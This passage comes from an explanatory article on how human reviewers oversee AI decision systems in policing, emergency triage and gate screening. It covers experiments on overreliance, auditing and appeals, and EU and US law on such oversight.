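Reviewers also need to stay willing to say "I don't know", so that they can pass the case to a colleague when they are unsure. In an experiment described in The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*, access to AI advice cut the share of "I don't know" answers from 44% to 3%. Accuracy fell from 27% to 9%, while confidence rose from 30% to 76%. Paying people for accuracy barely helped. The advice in this experiment was bad, so the figures don't measure the effect of AI advice in general.

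### Thin evidence from security and policing

The most closely related recent experiment in security is about identifying military targets. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries. Participants identified a target in an imagined scenario, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The cadets' trust in the algorithm was better calibrated than the public's.

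Military training may explain this, but the experiment can't show that it does, because the cadets were volunteers who differed from the public in other ways. A 12-minute survey is also far less stressful than a real operation.

Reviewers can also trust a system too little. Kahn and colleagues recall that in 1988 the combat system on the USS *Vincennes* correctly identified an Iranian aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected the identification and shot the plane down. ALGOPOL's *New publication about the influence of (explainable) AI on police officers’ judgment* (2023) describes research in which Dutch police officers trusted an AI recommendation only when it confirmed what they already thought, even if it came with an explanation. A reviewer who behaves this way adds little, because the advice never corrects their mistakes.

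More evidence is coming, but some of it will be weak. A British study advertised by the College of Policing sought at least 120 people with law enforcement or intelligence experience, about 24 for each version of the experiment. A rate of 50% measured in a group of 24 has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points.

A more accurate model may also make reviewers less likely to catch its errors. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that people make more errors by relying too much on automation when it is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. A more accurate model can still reduce the number of errors that become actions. If a new model cut the errors in the hypothetical example from 400 to 300 but the catch rate fell from 70% to 50%, 225 errors would become actions instead of 260.

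### Errors that leave no record

Reviewers and designers can learn from mistakes only if they find out about them. Suppose a gate system turns away 50 of 1,000 visitors and admits the rest, two of whom steal something. The records show two misses and no false alarms, even if 45 of the 50 people turned away were honest. An operator who relies on these records will make the system stricter, and it will then turn away more honest visitors while the records still show no false alarms.

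Medical records are more informative but have a similar gap. Patients the software rates as urgent get more tests, so doctors are more likely to find something. A patient rated as not urgent may go home without a diagnosis and turn up later at a different hospital. Correct predictions can also look like false alarms when early treatment prevents the predicted illness.

Retraining on such records can make the error permanent, as with the records of police searches discussed earlier.

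### Audits, appeals and incident reports

A random audit can check predictions in cases where the outcome would otherwise stay unknown. If a system screens visitors at a gate, for example, a guard could phone the hosts of 10 randomly chosen visitors it would turn away. If 9 of those visitors have appointments, the system is probably wrong about most of the people it rejects.

Reviewers need larger samples to estimate how often rare errors occur. Suppose an emergency service tells 5,000 callers that they don't need an ambulance, then calls back a random 200 and learns that 4 of them did. The best estimate is that 100 of the 5,000 callers, or 2%, needed one, but the true number could plausibly be from about 25 to 250. If the service found no such callers in its sample, the number could still be as high as 75.

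The European Union paper recommends samples that represent different groups, with more checks where the risk is high or confidence is low. An auditor who samples groups at different rates has to divide the number of errors found in each group by that group's sampling rate. If 6 errors come from a group sampled at 10% and 3 from one sampled at 1%, the estimated total is 6/0.10 + 3/0.01 = 60 + 300 = 360 errors, and most of them are in the second group. The sample also has to include decisions made with high confidence, since reviewers already see the uncertain ones.

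Audits should test the reviewers too. The same paper suggests adding simulated anomalies to reviewers' work to keep them alert, because attention declines when errors are rare. Auditors can also use these planted errors to estimate the catch rate, c. If reviewers spot 14 of 20, c is about 70%. In a live emergency system, the planted errors must never trigger a real response.

Appeals bring in information the system never had, such as that a visitor who "gave evasive answers" is hard of hearing. But people can appeal only if they know a decision went against them and have the time, language and confidence to challenge it. If only one in ten wrongly refused people appeals, 5 successful appeals suggest about 50 wrongful refusals. Few appeals are therefore weak evidence that a system is accurate, especially for people who struggle to use the appeals process. The person who hears the appeal should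 form a view before seeing the original prediction, or the appeal may repeat the first review.

In triage, an appeal has to be resolved within minutes. A patient who feels worse, or a relative who notices a change, needs a way to get a new assessment from a nurse without first getting the software to change its prediction.

Incident reports catch errors that cause serious enough harm to draw attention to a particular decision. They help investigators trace how the decision went wrong, provided the system kept its input text, prediction, confidence and action, along with the reviewer's response. They don't measure how common errors are, because errors that draw no attention, such as a gate system misjudging an honest visitor, never appear in them.

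### The law in December 2026

The EU's AI Act covers several of these uses, but most of the relevant duties have not started. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation published on EUR-Lex, postponed them from August 2026, partly because the technical standards were late.

| Use | What the law does | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits | Bans it | In force since 2 February 2025 |
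| Classifying emergency calls, dispatching emergency services, emergency patient triage | Imposes high-risk duties, including human oversight | 2 December 2027 |
| Police assessments of the risk of offending that don't rest solely on profiling | Imposes high-risk duties | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in certain regulated products, including many medical devices | Imposes high-risk duties | 2 August 2028 |
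| AI that performs safety functions in machinery, including many robots | Requires new safety rules under the separate machinery regulation | By 2 August 2028 |

The ban on crime prediction doesn't apply to AI that supports a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to a criminal activity. The police may therefore be able to use a system that helps them assess a suspect whom a camera recorded forcing a window, but they can't use one that flags a man as a future burglar purely from his age, address and personality.

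The wording on emergencies is broad. As reproduced in Statewatch's *Annex I*, it covers systems that set priorities for sending police, firefighters and medical aid, as well as emergency patient triage systems. Predictions of need outside emergencies can fall outside the high-risk rules. In one European Commission example, the rule on access to public services does not cover a system that identifies people who need preventive care but does not decide who is eligible. The high-risk list has no general entry for private security, so these duties may not apply to a company's gate robot unless it uses certain biometric methods or works for the police.

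Systems already on the market when the high-risk duties begin are exempt from them until their design changes significantly, and their makers can keep selling identical units. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if nothing changes. A private hospital could therefore keep using an unchanged triage program indefinitely.

Under the current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. They must also be able to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely too much on it. Awareness alone may achieve little, as the results from the AI-trained physicians in Pakistan suggest. The Act requires a second person's confirmation only for remote biometric identification, with exceptions for policing and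 border control, so it doesn't require one for triage or emergency dispatch.

It is also unclear what good oversight will look like in practice. By October 2026, the standards bodies had published only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk AI, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated that month.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if these have legal or similarly significant effects. It allows exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law. Under the first two, people can demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. A law that authorises such decisions must include suitable safeguards. Decisions based on health data, such as those in triage,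 face stricter limits. A separate directive sets similar limits for the police.

Adding a token human reviewer may not exempt a system from Article 22 of the GDPR. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if another company relies heavily on it. By the same logic, an urgency score that nurses almost always follow could count as an automated decision.

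The United States has no general federal equivalent, so the rules depend on the use. Federal law exempts software that advises health professionals from regulation as a medical device only if, among other conditions, the professionals can independently review the basis for its recommendations. Software that advises patients directly doesn't qualify. Anti-discrimination law also applies to hospitals that receive federal money. In California, a health insurer can't deny care as medically unnecessary on the basis of AI alone, because a qualified clinician has to make that decision.

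The US Constitution requires police to have specific facts before they stop or search someone, and a risk score alone may not provide those facts. An April 2025 White House memo directs federal agencies that use AI with a high impact on people's rights or safety to provide human oversight and a way to appeal. The memo doesn't bind local police departments, which do most American policing.

### Whether review mainly shifts blame

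Some critics argue that the main function of a human reviewer is to take the blame. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone" because they shield the technology and its owner from responsibility, much as a car's crumple zone shields the driver from the force of a crash. A dispatcher with 29 seconds per case can't realistically catch a subtle error, but their name is on the decision. If someone dies as a result, the company can call it human error and leave the software as it is.

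In response, the European Union paper argues that investigators should ask not only why the reviewer failed, but also why the system gave the reviewer too many alerts or too little information. Removing the reviewer wouldn't solve the blame problem, and it would leave a wrongly refused patient with nobody who could consider new information and change the decision.

This is a good defence of well-designed review, but the critics' point still applies wherever an organisation hasn't checked whether its review works. A hospital that doesn't know what share of wrong predictions its nurses catch has no basis for telling patients that human oversight makes its software safe. The organisation that chooses the software also sets the reviewers' workload, so it should bear the cost of the errors they miss. Otherwise it can save money by giving each reviewer more cases and then discipline reviewers for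 the resulting errors.
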